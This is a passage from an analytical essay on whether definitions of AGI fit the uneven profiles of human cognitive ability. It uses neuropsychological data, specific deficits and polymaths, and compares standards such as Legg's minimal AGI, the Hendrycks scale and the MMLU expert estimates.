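The clinicians who run these studies mostly want to know how often a healthy person scores low enough to suggest brain damage. Binder, Iverson and Brooks (2009) reviewed the research and concluded that healthy people normally have some abnormal scores. In the data of Heaton and colleagues (2004), 1,189 neurologically normal adults each took 25 or more tests. Of these adults, 87% had at least one score more than one standard deviation below average, and 34% had five or more. At two standard deviations below average, 28% had at least one such score. If 25 tests were independent, the 87% and 28% would be about 99% and 44%.

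Children show the same pattern on a much shorter battery. According to *Cognitive weaknesses or impairments on the NIH toolbox cognition battery*, 29.1% of a representative sample of American children and adolescents scored at or below the 9th percentile on at least one of five tests. If scores on the five tests were independent, the figure would be 38%.

The correlations also make low scores bunch together. Fewer people have a low score than if the scores were independent, but those who have one are more likely to have several. Crawford and colleagues (2007) simulated a million people taking an adult intelligence test that yields four main scores. If the scores were independent, 18.5% of people would be in the bottom 5% on at least one score and 1.4% on two or more. In the simulation, the figures were 13.2% and 4.6%.

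Low scores are not spread evenly across people. *Improving the Methodology for Identifying Mild Cognitive Impairment in Intellectually High-Functioning Adults* notes that people of superior intellect get far fewer of them than people of below-average intellect. In a sample of 327 healthy adults from Baltimore and Hartford, aged 18 to 92, age was usually the best predictor of how many low scores a person had, followed by education or estimated IQ. Some people have no low scores on any test in a battery, as the table would suggest.

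Most people have moderate strengths and weaknesses scattered around a personal average, rather than one severe weakness in an otherwise even profile. *Within-Person Test Score Distributions* examined how each healthy adult's scores on 30 measures were spread around that person's own average. Nobody's scores were abnormally lopsided, and fewer than 5% of participants had unusually many extreme scores. Victor Del Bene, a neuropsychologist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told the university that in healthy humans "there is always some variability".

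All of these percentiles compare people with one another, so somebody has to be in the bottom 5% however well everyone does. A healthy adult who remembers fewer words from a list than 95% of her peers can still remember a shopping list. These studies show that people are uneven relative to one another, but they don't show that anyone is unable to do the tasks, which the argument about the all-tasks standard depends on.

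### How much of it is measurement error

Some of the gap between a person's best and worst scores comes from things other than ability. *Results of scoping review do not support mild traumatic brain injury*, a commentary on concussion research, lists ordinary reasons for a low score, such as a lapse of attention, a misunderstood instruction or boredom with the testing. The best and worst of 32 scores are also probably the ones that luck affected most.

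The University of Virginia's *Cognitive Scores Vary as Much within Test Takers as Between Age Groups* reports an experiment in which the psychologist Timothy Salthouse gave people 16 common tests three times over two weeks. A person's scores on the same test varied about as much as scores vary between people in different age groups. A participant might perform like a 20-year-old on Monday and a 45-year-old on Friday. Such variation makes it hard to apply any definition of general intelligence based only on whether a person can do a task.

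Still, measurement error can't account for most of the unevenness. If each test has a reliability of 0.8 and scores correlate at 0.4, then 60% of the variance in scores comes from something other than the general factor, and a third of that is measurement error. Removing the error would reduce the expected gap between a person's best and worst of 32 scores from about 3.2 to about 2.9 standard deviations. The reduction would be larger with less reliable tests. When Schretlen and colleagues left out each person's best and worst scores, 27% of the participants still had a gap of more than three standard deviations.

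Genetic research also suggests that the unevenness isn't pure noise, which can't be inherited. Deary and colleagues describe an analysis of seven cognitive tests in which a general genetic factor explained an average of 58% of the genetic variance, ranging from 9% to 95% for individual tests. Much of the rest presumably reflects genetic influences on more specific abilities.

Abilities also change unevenly with age. Deary and colleagues explain that vocabulary and general knowledge hold up well into old age, while processing speed, memory and abstract reasoning decline from young or middle adulthood. A person would therefore do best on some tests at twenty-five and on others at sixty.

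### Specific lifelong deficits

Some unevenness is much more specific than the scatter on a test battery. The neurologist and writer Oliver Sacks had lifelong difficulty recognising faces, and described apologising to a bearded man who turned out to be his own reflection. People with developmental prosopagnosia, or face blindness, typically have normal general intelligence. They can see a face well and describe its features but can't reliably tell whose it is.

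Estimates of how common lifelong face blindness is depend on the cutoff. Kennerknecht and colleagues (2006) found 17 cases among 689 German school pupils and medical students, or about 2.5%. DeGutis and colleagues (2023) tested more than 3,000 adults online and applied other researchers' criteria, getting estimates from well under 1% to more than 5%.

Dyslexia, a persistent difficulty in reading words accurately and fluently, is more common. Most estimates are between 5% and 10% of people. These too depend on the cutoff, since reading ability varies continuously. People with dyslexia can still achieve great things intellectually. Carol Greider, who has spoken about being dyslexic, shared a Nobel Prize for her work on how cells protect their chromosomes.

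Tone deafness, or congenital amusia, is rarer than people used to think. The traditional figure of 4% came from a single test in 1980. Peretz and Vuvan (2017) used three listening tests and a questionnaire with about 20,000 people and estimated 1.5%. They also found that musical training didn't reduce the deficit, and that it mostly occurred without other cognitive disorders, apart from some trouble with spatial orientation.

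The surgeon who can't read music could learn to, so she might still meet a definition based on learning. A surgeon with amusia probably couldn't learn to hear a wrong note in a melody, so she would fail under either definition, but nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence.

If these three conditions occurred independently, at rates of 2.5%, 7% and 1.5%, about 11% of people would have at least one of them. The share of people with some specific deficit is probably higher, because there are other such conditions, including severe difficulty with arithmetic. That is still a minority, so these conditions don't show that everyone fails some basic task. Many people with them also find a way around the problem. A face-blind teacher may know her pupils by their voices and hair, and a dyslexic scientist may read slowly but well enough. Whether they count as unable to do the task depends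 on how well they must do it and under what circumstances.

### Training time

The evidence so far leaves out most of the tasks that make the all-tasks standard hard to meet. In *Abilities and skills*, a chapter on comparing people with machines, Ackerman points out that a broad intelligence test doesn't show whether someone is good at physics, carpentry, medicine or plumbing. At best, it helps predict who would succeed in training. During the First World War, psychologists developed separate "trade tests" to find out who could already work as an electrician or a cook, and the most successful tests made candidates demonstrate the skill.

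Ackerman also distinguishes knowing facts from knowing how to do something. Writing out a Beethoven sonata from memory takes the first kind of knowledge, and playing it takes the second. A person can have either without the other, so one sonata provides at least two tasks.

The time it takes to learn these skills is enough to settle the strongest version of the premise. Holding a conversation in a language is a cognitive task, and the world has about 7,000 living languages. The US Foreign Service Institute, which trains diplomats, allows at least 600 class hours for languages close to English and about 2,200 for Japanese. At 600 hours each, all 7,000 would take 4.2 million hours. Someone who studied sixteen hours a day from birth to age eighty would have about 467,000 hours, so learning every language would take about nine such lifetimes and leave no time for other skills.

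A language is easier to learn if you already know a related one, so a Norwegian speaker doesn't need 600 hours for Danish. But the average would have to fall to about 67 hours per language for one person to learn them all in a lifetime, even with no time spent revising what they'd forgotten. That isn't realistic for anyone, because most of the world's languages aren't closely related to one another.

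The same applies to professional work. Ackerman notes that people can only become good at diagnosing from X-rays through long and varied training, though researchers dispute how much practice explains the differences between experts.

Jones (2009) argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* that the constraint is getting tighter. As knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything new, and people can respond by studying longer or learning a narrower field. Using data on inventors with US patents, he found that later inventors were older at their first invention, less likely to move between fields, and more likely to work in teams than earlier ones. This is good evidence about the frontier of research but weaker evidence about general competence, because adding to a field takes much more than being able to work in it. People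 may also specialise because it benefits them, as when a doctor never learns accounting because they have no reason to.

### Polymaths

The best counterexamples are people like Thomas Young, an English physician born in 1773. He showed that light behaves like a wave, explained astigmatism, and made some of the first progress in deciphering the Egyptian text on the Rosetta Stone. More recently, Herbert Simon won both the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and the Nobel prize in economics.

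Such people show that excellence in one field doesn't rule out excellence in another, and some evidence suggests that the two go together. Root-Bernstein and colleagues (2008) found that Nobel laureates in science were more likely than other scientists to have hobbies in the arts and crafts, although having a hobby doesn't imply mastering it.

In Scientific American's *Too Hard For Science?*, the psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman suggests two reasons why very few polymaths exist today. Mastering a field may now take so long that nobody has time for several, or genius may be specific to one field. To test which is right, he imagines persuading people like Mark Zuckerberg and Lady Gaga to give up their careers and spend ten years trying to become great at each other's. Researchers would need to do this with many famous people and give them all equal support, so he doesn't expect the experiment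 to happen.

If time is the obstacle to meeting the all-tasks standard, a polymath with a thousand years might keep adding fields, and her failure in a normal lifetime would be due more to the length of human life than to the limits of human intelligence. If genius is specific to a field, she would fail however long she lived. The positive correlations between abilities somewhat favour the first explanation, but they come from tests that take minutes, so they can't show what would happen over centuries.

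No polymath comes close to doing every task. Thomas Young worked in perhaps half a dozen fields, and he wasn't the best in all of them. Jean-François Champollion, who knew Coptic far better, went on to decipher the hieroglyphs, and Young's medical practice was never a great success. Biographers also write much less about what polymaths couldn't do than about what they achieved, and some abilities were never measured, such as Young's memory for faces.

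### Which versions of the premise hold

The claim that "no human performs well on every cognitive task that humans can do" is true if "every" is taken literally. Nobody has time to learn all the languages, let alone all the professions, so the claim holds regardless of psychology or how ability is distributed. Requiring only ordinary competence instead of expertise doesn't change this, because nobody could become competent in 7,000 languages. The argument needs only the weaker claim that generally intelligent people have gaps in their abilities, which is equally secure.

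The answer is different for shorter lists such as Google DeepMind's ten faculties, which are the kind of list the model was made for. At plausible correlations between the faculties, the model predicts that between 4% and 9% of adults would beat the median on all ten. Some people are probably even in the top 1% on all ten, since the model would have to overestimate their number by a factor of tens of thousands for the expected number to fall below one.

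Between these extremes, the share of people who meet the standard depends on how strongly the tasks correlate as well as how many there are. For two abilities with correlation ρ, the share of people above the median on both is 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/2π, with the angle in radians. Splitting arithmetic into two tasks that correlate at 0.95 hardly changes the share, because 45% of people beat the median on both, compared with 50% on one. At a correlation of 0.18, the average for the least typical task that Erceg and colleagues used, only 28% do. So more people could satisfy a definition with a thousand closely related reasoning puzzles than one with twenty tasks as different as recognising faces, hearing wrong notes and finding the way home.

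## Using the breadth of a typical person

One way to keep people inside the definition is to drop the tasks that only some people can do. If general intelligence is what ordinary adults have, a machine should have to do the cognitive tasks that most adults can do, about as well as they do them. Under this typical-breadth standard, the surgeon doesn't have to read music, because plenty of adults can't, and nobody has to learn 7,000 languages. The remaining tasks include following a conversation and remembering it the next day, learning a card game, and noticing that a friend is upset.

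The typical-breadth standard has two advantages over the all-tasks standard. It fits how people use the idea of general intelligence, since they apply it to neighbours and colleagues, very few of whom are polymaths. It is also more stable, because it doesn't depend on what the most unusual people can do. If someone invented and mastered a very difficult kind of puzzle, the all-tasks standard would become harder to meet, though nobody else's intelligence would have changed. The typical-breadth standard would stay the same until most people could do the puzzle.

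### Legg's minimal AGI

Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder who suggested the name AGI to Goertzel, defends a standard of this kind in an interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry, Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (2025). He uses "minimal AGI" for a machine that can do at least "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". He sets the bar there because a system could meet a lower one while failing at things we expect of people, and many people would fail a much higher one even though we believe that people have some sort of general intelligence. Legg doesn't expect minimal AGI to transform the world by itself, since a typical person isn't going to invent the successor to quantum theory. He uses "full AGI" for a system that covers the whole range of human cognition.

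Legg's test has two stages. Researchers first assemble a large suite of tasks, perhaps thousands, on which they know how people typically perform. A system that fails any of them isn't a minimal AGI. If it passes them all, a team then spends a month or more looking for a cognitive task that people can typically do and the system can't. The team may look inside the system and try anything they like. If they find such a task, the system fails "by definition", and if they don't, Legg would accept it as an AGI for most practical purposes.

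The second stage exists because developers can build a system that handles any fixed list of tasks but can't do other basic things. In December 2025 Legg thought that current models would fail, mainly because they are weak at continual learning and visual reasoning, and he put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50%.

It is less clear that a person would pass. If "typical performance" means the median, then at a correlation of 0.5 between tasks, the 1/(n + 1) rule implies that only one person in 1,001 would beat it on all of a thousand tasks. Legg probably means something easier, such as doing each task to an ordinary standard. If 95% of adults can do each task, the same model implies that about 19% can do all thousand.

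The second stage would be even harder for a person. A team with two months to study the surgeon could probably find something that most people can do and she can't, such as recognising faces or hearing a wrong note. Legg could reply that the search gathers evidence about an unfamiliar kind of system, and that we don't need this evidence about a person. That seems reasonable, but it changes the role of the test. Surviving the search would be strong evidence of general intelligence, while a single failure would matter only if the missing ability were important enough.

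### Ten faculties and a sample of adults

Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, propose to measure a system against real people in three steps. The first is to test it on a broad set of tasks covering ten faculties. Eight of these are basic:

- perception
- generation, which means producing outputs such as speech, text, movements or computer commands
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
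- metacognition, or knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. Each task should isolate one ability as far as possible. The researchers want the tasks kept private so that no system can train on the answers. They also want an independent third party to audit the tasks and the results.

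In the second step, researchers give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with a secondary education, who get the same instructions, response format and tools as the system. In the third step, they calculate what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each of the ten faculties. These percentages make up the system's cognitive profile.

This is only a proposal so far, and the published profiles are of hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues think existing tests can't produce profiles of real systems because they leave large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They also want to test whole systems, including any built-in software, but they admit that this is a bit like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when you hand her a calculator.

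Burnell and colleagues don't make any one profile the threshold for AGI. But a system that scores above the median on all ten faculties would not be the machine equivalent of a typical person. At the correlations estimated earlier, only 4% to 9% of adults have that profile. They describe a system that falls below the median on at least one faculty as having "significant cognitive weaknesses", a description that would also apply to the other 91% to 96% of adults.

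They also write that a system with the better profile, above all ten medians, can match the capabilities of "at least 50% of the human sample". This is true of each faculty separately, but it could be misread as saying that the system matches the same half of the sample on all ten. If a system is exactly at the median on every faculty and the correlation between each pair of faculties is 0.5, 82% of people are better than it on some faculties and worse on others.

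The claim holds up much better at the top of the range. Burnell and colleagues suggest that a system at the 99th percentile on every faculty can match almost anyone in the sample on every one. In the model, such a system beats about 93% of people on all ten faculties.

### The median human and the skilled human

Genewein and colleagues require less, only that an AGI reach the median human level on *most* cognitive tasks. They expect the first such system to be superhuman at many tasks, because current models already are. They don't think the exact threshold matters much, since they treat intelligence as a continuum and are mainly interested in levels above the threshold.

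They equate their definition with "Competent AGI", one of the five levels in the scheme that Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023. But that scheme compares AI with *skilled* humans rather than typical ones. Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?* that a Competent AGI performs at the 50th percentile of skilled humans across a wide range of non-physical tasks. The expert level is the 90th percentile, and a superintelligence outperforms everyone. Todd prefers the comparison with skilled humans because employers don't fill most jobs with randomly selected people.

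The median human and the median skilled human probably perform about equally well on tasks that need no special training, such as remembering a shopping list. They are very far apart on reading X-rays, where the median skilled human is a working radiologist and the median human can't do the task at all. If the list of tasks includes many specialised ones, a standard based on the median skilled human excludes nearly everyone, because nobody has most of the skills.

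The plain median, by contrast, can be far too easy to match. Most people score zero in any given language, such as Hungarian, so a system that spoke no language would match the median human in almost every one of the world's 7,000 languages. If most tasks on a list are specialised, a system could reach the median on most of them by doing nothing. "Median human level on most tasks" is therefore a sensible requirement only if the list is limited to tasks that typical people can do, and someone still has to choose those tasks.

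### The well-educated adult

Hendrycks and colleagues do provide a list of ten equally weighted areas, which come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. Aguilera Briones considers the theory's age an advantage, because nobody can quietly narrow the list after seeing how a system performs. The table shows the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave two OpenAI models.

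| Area (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

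Newer totals are hard to find. In August 2026 the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave only these two, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, published in November 2026, relied on the scores in the original paper. Current models would almost certainly do better. The reasoning area includes abstract puzzles like those in the ARC-AGI tests. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the latest of these tests, ARC-AGI-3, with software that preserved its reasoning between requests, and 62.7% without it.

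In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, who helped write the definition, gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. When AI Frontiers reposted the article, he added that the latest models had made him more confident in this forecast.

A system must score 100% to count as an AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that this score represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every dimension they test, not an ordinary graduate. Burnell and colleagues criticize existing benchmarks, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance, so one can only estimate how many adults would reach 100%.

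Probably very few people would score 100%. One sample question is to find the value of *k* that makes the integral of *kxe*⁻²ˣ from zero to infinity equal 1. A historian who last did calculus at eighteen could easily lose the two points for that subject. Khoja and Hiscott mention that people average 88.9% on part of a spatial reasoning test called SPACE, so even some of the visual tasks are not trivial for humans. A surgeon with amusia who did everything else perfectly would score 99%, losing only the point for musical judgement. If mastering an area meant being in the top quarter of well-educated adults, the model with a correlation of 0.5 implies that about one in 70 would master all ten.

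The threshold is 100% and no area can earn more than 10 points, so reaching it requires full marks in every area. Strength in one area therefore can't make up for weakness in another, even though the points are added up. This makes the definition an all-tasks standard with a shorter list of tasks.

Passing might not be enough for AGI either. Todd guesses that a system could score 100% and still lack abilities that are hard to benchmark. Legg's second stage is meant to find that sort of gap.

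### Three repairs

The simplest fix is to require only the tasks that nearly every healthy adult can do. How many people meet this standard depends heavily on what "nearly every" means. With a thousand tasks and a correlation of 0.5, the share of adults who can do them all is 19% if 95% of adults can do each task, 52% if 99% can, and 86% if 99.9% can. Even these figures may be too high, because conditions such as face blindness and amusia have little to do with general ability.

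The common floor contains only the abilities that nearly everyone shares, so it leaves out most of what people can do. The composite human has every ability that anyone has. A real person falls between the two, with the shared abilities plus many others, such as a trade, a second language or a detailed knowledge of football. A system with only the shared abilities would be less capable than almost any adult.

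The second repair is to average a system's results so that strengths offset weaknesses. Genewein and colleagues do this in their more theoretical passages, using Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence as average performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on simpler ones. An average suits people's uneven abilities because it doesn't matter which things a person is bad at. The pass mark can't be the median person's average, though, because half of all people fall below that. It has to be near the bottom of the ordinary range if ordinary adults are supposed to meet it.

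An average can hide a severe gap. A system at the very top of the human range on five faculties and the very bottom on the other five would average around the 50th percentile. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% on their scale while being unable to store long-term memories, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend reporting the whole profile. They also compare the mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power. If that is right, strength in one area often can't make up for weakness in another.

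The third repair, requiring "almost all" tasks, depends on how many exceptions it allows. With ten faculties and a correlation of 0.5, slightly more than half of adults are above the median on at least five, and slightly less than half on at least six. So for most adults to pass, a rule set at the median would have to allow five failures out of ten, far more than "almost all" suggests.

Using the breadth of a typical person works much better with easy tasks. Suppose there are a hundred tasks and 95% of adults can do each one. Then 44% of adults can do all hundred, 77% can do at least ninety-five, and 90% can do at least eighty-five. But the fifteen exceptions could be any of the tasks, including every task that involves remembering something new.

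| Requirement | Share of adults who meet it | What a system could pass without |
|---|---|---|
| Above the median on all ten faculties | 9% | Nothing the ten faculties cover |
| A thousand tasks, each of which 99% of adults can do | 52% | Any skill that takes special training |
| An average at least as good as the median adult's | 50% | Any one faculty, including memory |
| At least 85 of a hundred tasks, each of which 95% of adults can do | 90% | Any fifteen of the tasks |

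The figures assume a correlation of 0.5 throughout, so they are illustrations more than estimates. They suggest that no single rule will be enough. A combination seems more promising. It would set a low minimum for a few abilities that people can hardly manage without, such as learning and memory, and require an average across everything else that most adults would reach. The surgeon would pass easily and the amnesiac system would fail. But someone would have to explain why learning is essential and telling one tune from another is not, and "most people can do it" isn't an adequate reason, since it applies to both.

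### Breadth and depth without a list

Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks describe general intelligence without using a fixed list. According to Johnson, their *Nature* essay treats it as sufficient breadth and depth. Breadth means abilities in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth means performing strongly within them.

They judge whether a system has enough of both by going through increasingly demanding levels of evidence:

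- The first level is basic literacy and an adequate conversation.
- The second includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans ever achieve.

According to the paper, the best language models have reached the first two levels. Most people never reach the second level, so reaching it can't be a requirement for general intelligence, only extra evidence of it.

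This standard handles human unevenness better than any of the numerical ones, because a person can lack hundreds of skills and still have plenty of breadth. But it gives little guidance in disputed cases. If a system is excellent in five domains and hopeless in a sixth, critics might disagree about whether it is broad enough, and the standard doesn't settle which of them is right.

Daniel Story objects at Daily Nous that the authors are inconsistent in applying their starting definition, which covers "almost all" human cognitive tasks. When critics say that some of these tasks involve moving and acting in the physical world, the authors accuse them of anthropocentric bias. Story finds this puzzling, since the authors chose to define general intelligence by what humans can do.

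The authors could reply that motor control isn't cognitive. Hendrycks and colleagues make roughly this argument and leave out motor skills and touch, because they want to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". Even so, they award one of their hundred points for moving a pointer quickly and accurately. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) starts from the same psychological theory but gives sensory and motor abilities half the total weight when it scores how general a computational model is. Burnell and colleagues include motor movements in their generation faculty. So researchers who consult the same psychology disagree about which abilities count as cognitive.

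Alternatively, bodily tasks could be the exceptions that "almost all" allows. This works if movement counts as one domain among many, but not if tying a shoelace, catching a ball and threading a needle each count separately.

Their best defence is the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who for much of his life communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Nobody thinks he lost his general intelligence as he lost the ability to move. Will Conner, another commenter, objects that Hawking was still an embodied human being who acted on his own goals, unlike a brain in a vat. Conner is right, and Hawking had also spent his childhood learning about the world with a working body. The example therefore shows that someone can have general intelligence without currently being able to do most bodily tasks, though not that a mind could develop without a body. This is the same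 kind of argument as the one about the surgeon.

Story's objection therefore succeeds against the starting definition but not against the standard of breadth and depth. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post on the essay, criticizes it for shifting from general intelligence to AGI. Separating the two would help here, because an AGI that has to match human performance might need to do the bodily tasks, though general intelligence itself might not require them.

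### Children, and blind and deaf people

The typical-breadth standard is based on adults, so young children fail it. A four-year-old can't read a contract, do algebra or plan a two-week trip. Yet she is learning a language, making up games and working out what other people want, and most people would say she already has general intelligence or is well on the way to it.

Intelligence tests deal with this by comparing children with others of the same age. That doesn't help with a machine, which has no relevant age. The standard could instead credit children with what they will be able to learn, but it would then be based on learning rather than performance.

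Burnell and colleagues leave children out of their sample because they want to know how well systems will cope with real-world situations, which call for knowledge and abilities that usually develop fully only in adulthood and through formal education. They exclude adults who didn't finish secondary school for the same reason. This is a fair way to choose a yardstick, but it doesn't imply that the people left out lack general intelligence. Most adults in the world couldn't read a few centuries ago, but they were still generally intelligent.

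Blind people and deaf people are a harder case for the numerical standards. On the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, a blind adult would lose the 10 points for visual processing and most of the 4 for visual working memory. A deaf adult would lose most or all of the 10 for auditory processing and the 2 for auditory working memory. Hendrycks and colleagues designed the scale for machines and don't propose to score people with it, but they present it as a measure of the abilities that make up general intelligence. The blind adult scores below 90% even if she gets everything else right, while the system with amnesia scores 90%. Ranking the system above her is clearly wrong, because she can learn a new job, keep a promise and remember what happened last week.

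One could credit her for reaching the same ends by other means. She may read in braille, find her way by sound and touch, and recognise her friends by their voices. A psychologist testing her would normally omit or replace the visual tasks. With adjustments like these, the standard requires only that she can find her way or recognise a friend by some means, and she passes. Recognising a colour by sight has no such substitute, so it would have to be removed from the list or allowed as an exception.

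Adjusting the list for her relies on an earlier judgement that she has general intelligence. If general intelligence consisted in meeting a fixed standard of typical breadth, we couldn't justify changing the standard just because people we consider generally intelligent failed it. Typical breadth is easier to defend as sufficient for general intelligence than as necessary. A system that can do what typical adults do, including learning and remembering, would have as much breadth as the people we already call generally intelligent, while one that falls short might still have as much as a child does.

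## Using a highly capable human in each task

A system with a typical adult's breadth could still be of little use to a hospital, which needs people who can read X-rays, audit accounts and draft contracts. Most adults can't do these jobs, so the typical-breadth standard leaves them out. The best-in-each-task standard includes them by comparing the system with a radiologist on X-rays, an accountant on accounts and a lawyer on contracts. No single person could match all three, but defenders of the standard don't mind, because they mean it as a target for machines.

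### Why a target for machines needn't fit people

People specialise because training takes years and each of them has only one working life. A hospital doesn't need its surgeon to audit accounts, because it also employs an accountant. Software doesn't have this limit, since a company can train a program once and then run ten thousand copies, some in radiology and others in accounts. Each copy competes with whoever does that job now, so the program's economic effect depends on whether it matches a capable worker in each job. A program that did every job only as well as the median adult would replace very few of the hospital's trained staff. No human meets the all-tasks standard, but on this reasoning that isn't a flaw in the standard.

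This is a strong reason to compare machines with specialists, but a weaker reason to call the result general intelligence, because the hospital could get the same work done by one program that does all the jobs or by a hundred programs that do one each. A single flexible system might be cheaper to build than a hundred narrow ones, and it could take on jobs that nobody had planned for. But then the target is still only for machines to cover the jobs, and generality is a means of reaching it.

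Legg wants a higher bar than his "minimal AGI" for a different reason. In the Google DeepMind interview, he argues that a machine matching typical people wouldn't show that its makers know "all the recipes and algorithms" behind extraordinary feats, such as inventing a physical theory or composing a great symphony. Only "full AGI", which covers the whole range of human cognition, would show that. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. Superintelligence lies beyond full AGI, and Legg says every definition of it he has tried has significant problems.

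Mozart and Einstein were different people, so a full AGI would have to match a composite human. Legg's reason doesn't quite require this, though. If one training method produced a system that could do physics like Einstein and another that could compose like Mozart, the inventors would know how to build both, even if neither system could do the other's work. Human brains are a bit like this, since people with broadly similar brains end up with very different abilities.

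### High-level machine intelligence and replacement AI

The best-known AI forecasts use a version of the best-in-each-task standard. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of 352 machine learning researchers, defines "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Grace, Stewart and colleagues kept this definition for the 2023 survey that produced the 2047 forecast, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They told respondents to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being eligible to serve on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

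Because the definition refers to "machines", many narrow systems could satisfy it together, as with Nilsson's employment test. As worded, it also includes physical tasks, but Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents pictured physical work when they thought about automating occupations and not when they thought about automating tasks. This is one of several possible explanations they give for the 69-year gap between the two forecasts. Another is that respondents asked about occupations had first estimated dates for four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), which may have made automation seem harder. They don't know which is right. If respondents imagined different lists when they read "every task", the average of their answers isn't a forecast of any one event.

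Later forecasts used different wording. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes an earlier exercise that dropped the condition about cost and counted only cognitive tasks. The median date was 2030. The participants had chosen to enter a forecasting contest, so the wording can't explain the whole difference from 2047.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the most precise version of this standard. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute asked a panel when most of the panel's members would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave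 an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050.

Hendrycks and colleagues keep this kind of standard out of their definition of AGI. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for AI that performs almost all tasks more effectively and affordably than people, making human labour economically obsolete. They include physical tasks in this category but not in AGI. They expect that some of the types of AI they list could arrive before AGI and others after.

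| Standard | Human comparator | Physical tasks? | Cost | One system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AGI | The full range of human cognition | No | Not specified | Apparently |
| High-level machine intelligence | Workers at every task | Yes | Lower than a worker's | Not necessarily |
| Replacement AI | People at almost all tasks | Yes | Lower than a person's | Yes |
| Forecasting Research Institute's AGI | 90th-percentile professional in each occupation | No | Up to five times a person's | Yes |

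A system that outperformed the best lawyers and accountants but cost three times their salaries would count as AGI for the institute's panel. It wouldn't count as high-level machine intelligence, though, and few firms would replace their staff with it.

### Marcus's calculator

In 2023 Legg defined AGI on social media as better than typical human performance on virtually all the cognitive tasks that humans can typically do. He added that some people now wanted a standard so high that most humans wouldn't meet it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that humans are terrible at multidigit arithmetic, and that he would never buy a calculator that was merely better than the average human. He wouldn't want one that was only better than the best human either, because people buy calculators to be right every time. He thinks an AGI should likewise do what people ask, decline what it can't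 do, and distinguish between the two.

His argument works well against average performance as a goal for engineers, but it also counts against the best-in-each-task standard, because even the best human at arithmetic makes mistakes. For some tasks, the right level of performance depends on what the job requires, regardless of how well any human does it, just as a bridge has to carry its load regardless of how much people can carry.

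The argument is less convincing as an account of general intelligence. People who often get sums wrong still have general intelligence, which a calculator lacks even if it is always right. So Marcus has given a reason to want reliable machines, but not a reason to think that general intelligence requires reliability beyond the human range. His own definition, from about a year and a half earlier, required only resourcefulness and reliability "comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". In 2025 he also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, which uses a well-educated adult as its standard of comparison.

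### How test designers build a composite human

The best-in-each-task standard requires a score for a capable human in each task. Test designers usually get these scores by combining results from different people, and sometimes by guessing.

MMLU, introduced by Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, is a good historical example. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, ranging from elementary mathematics to professional medicine and law. To estimate how experts would do, they looked up the 95th-percentile score among people who had taken the real exams behind the questions, which was about 87% for the US medical licensing exam. Where they couldn't find a figure, they made an educated guess. They estimated expert accuracy on the whole test at 89.8%. Crowd workers with no special training scored 34.5%. Each question has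 four options, so guessing at random scores 25%. If people either know an answer or guess at random, the crowd workers knew about 13% of the answers and the composite expert would know about 86%.

The 89.8% is a rough estimate of what a panel would score if each question went to a top candidate in that subject, rather than any one person's score. The model used earlier, with a correlation of 0.5, implies that only about one person in 120,000 would be in the top 5% on all 57 subjects, even if everyone had studied all of them. In reality, hardly anyone takes both the medical and the legal exams.

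The expert estimate can show whether a system's overall MMLU score is roughly in the range of specialists, but is too imprecise for fine comparisons. In 2020 the largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9%, clearly below that range. When Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, it reported a score of 90.0% and described this as the first time a model had outperformed human experts on MMLU, but that was 0.2 points above an estimate that consisted partly of guesses.

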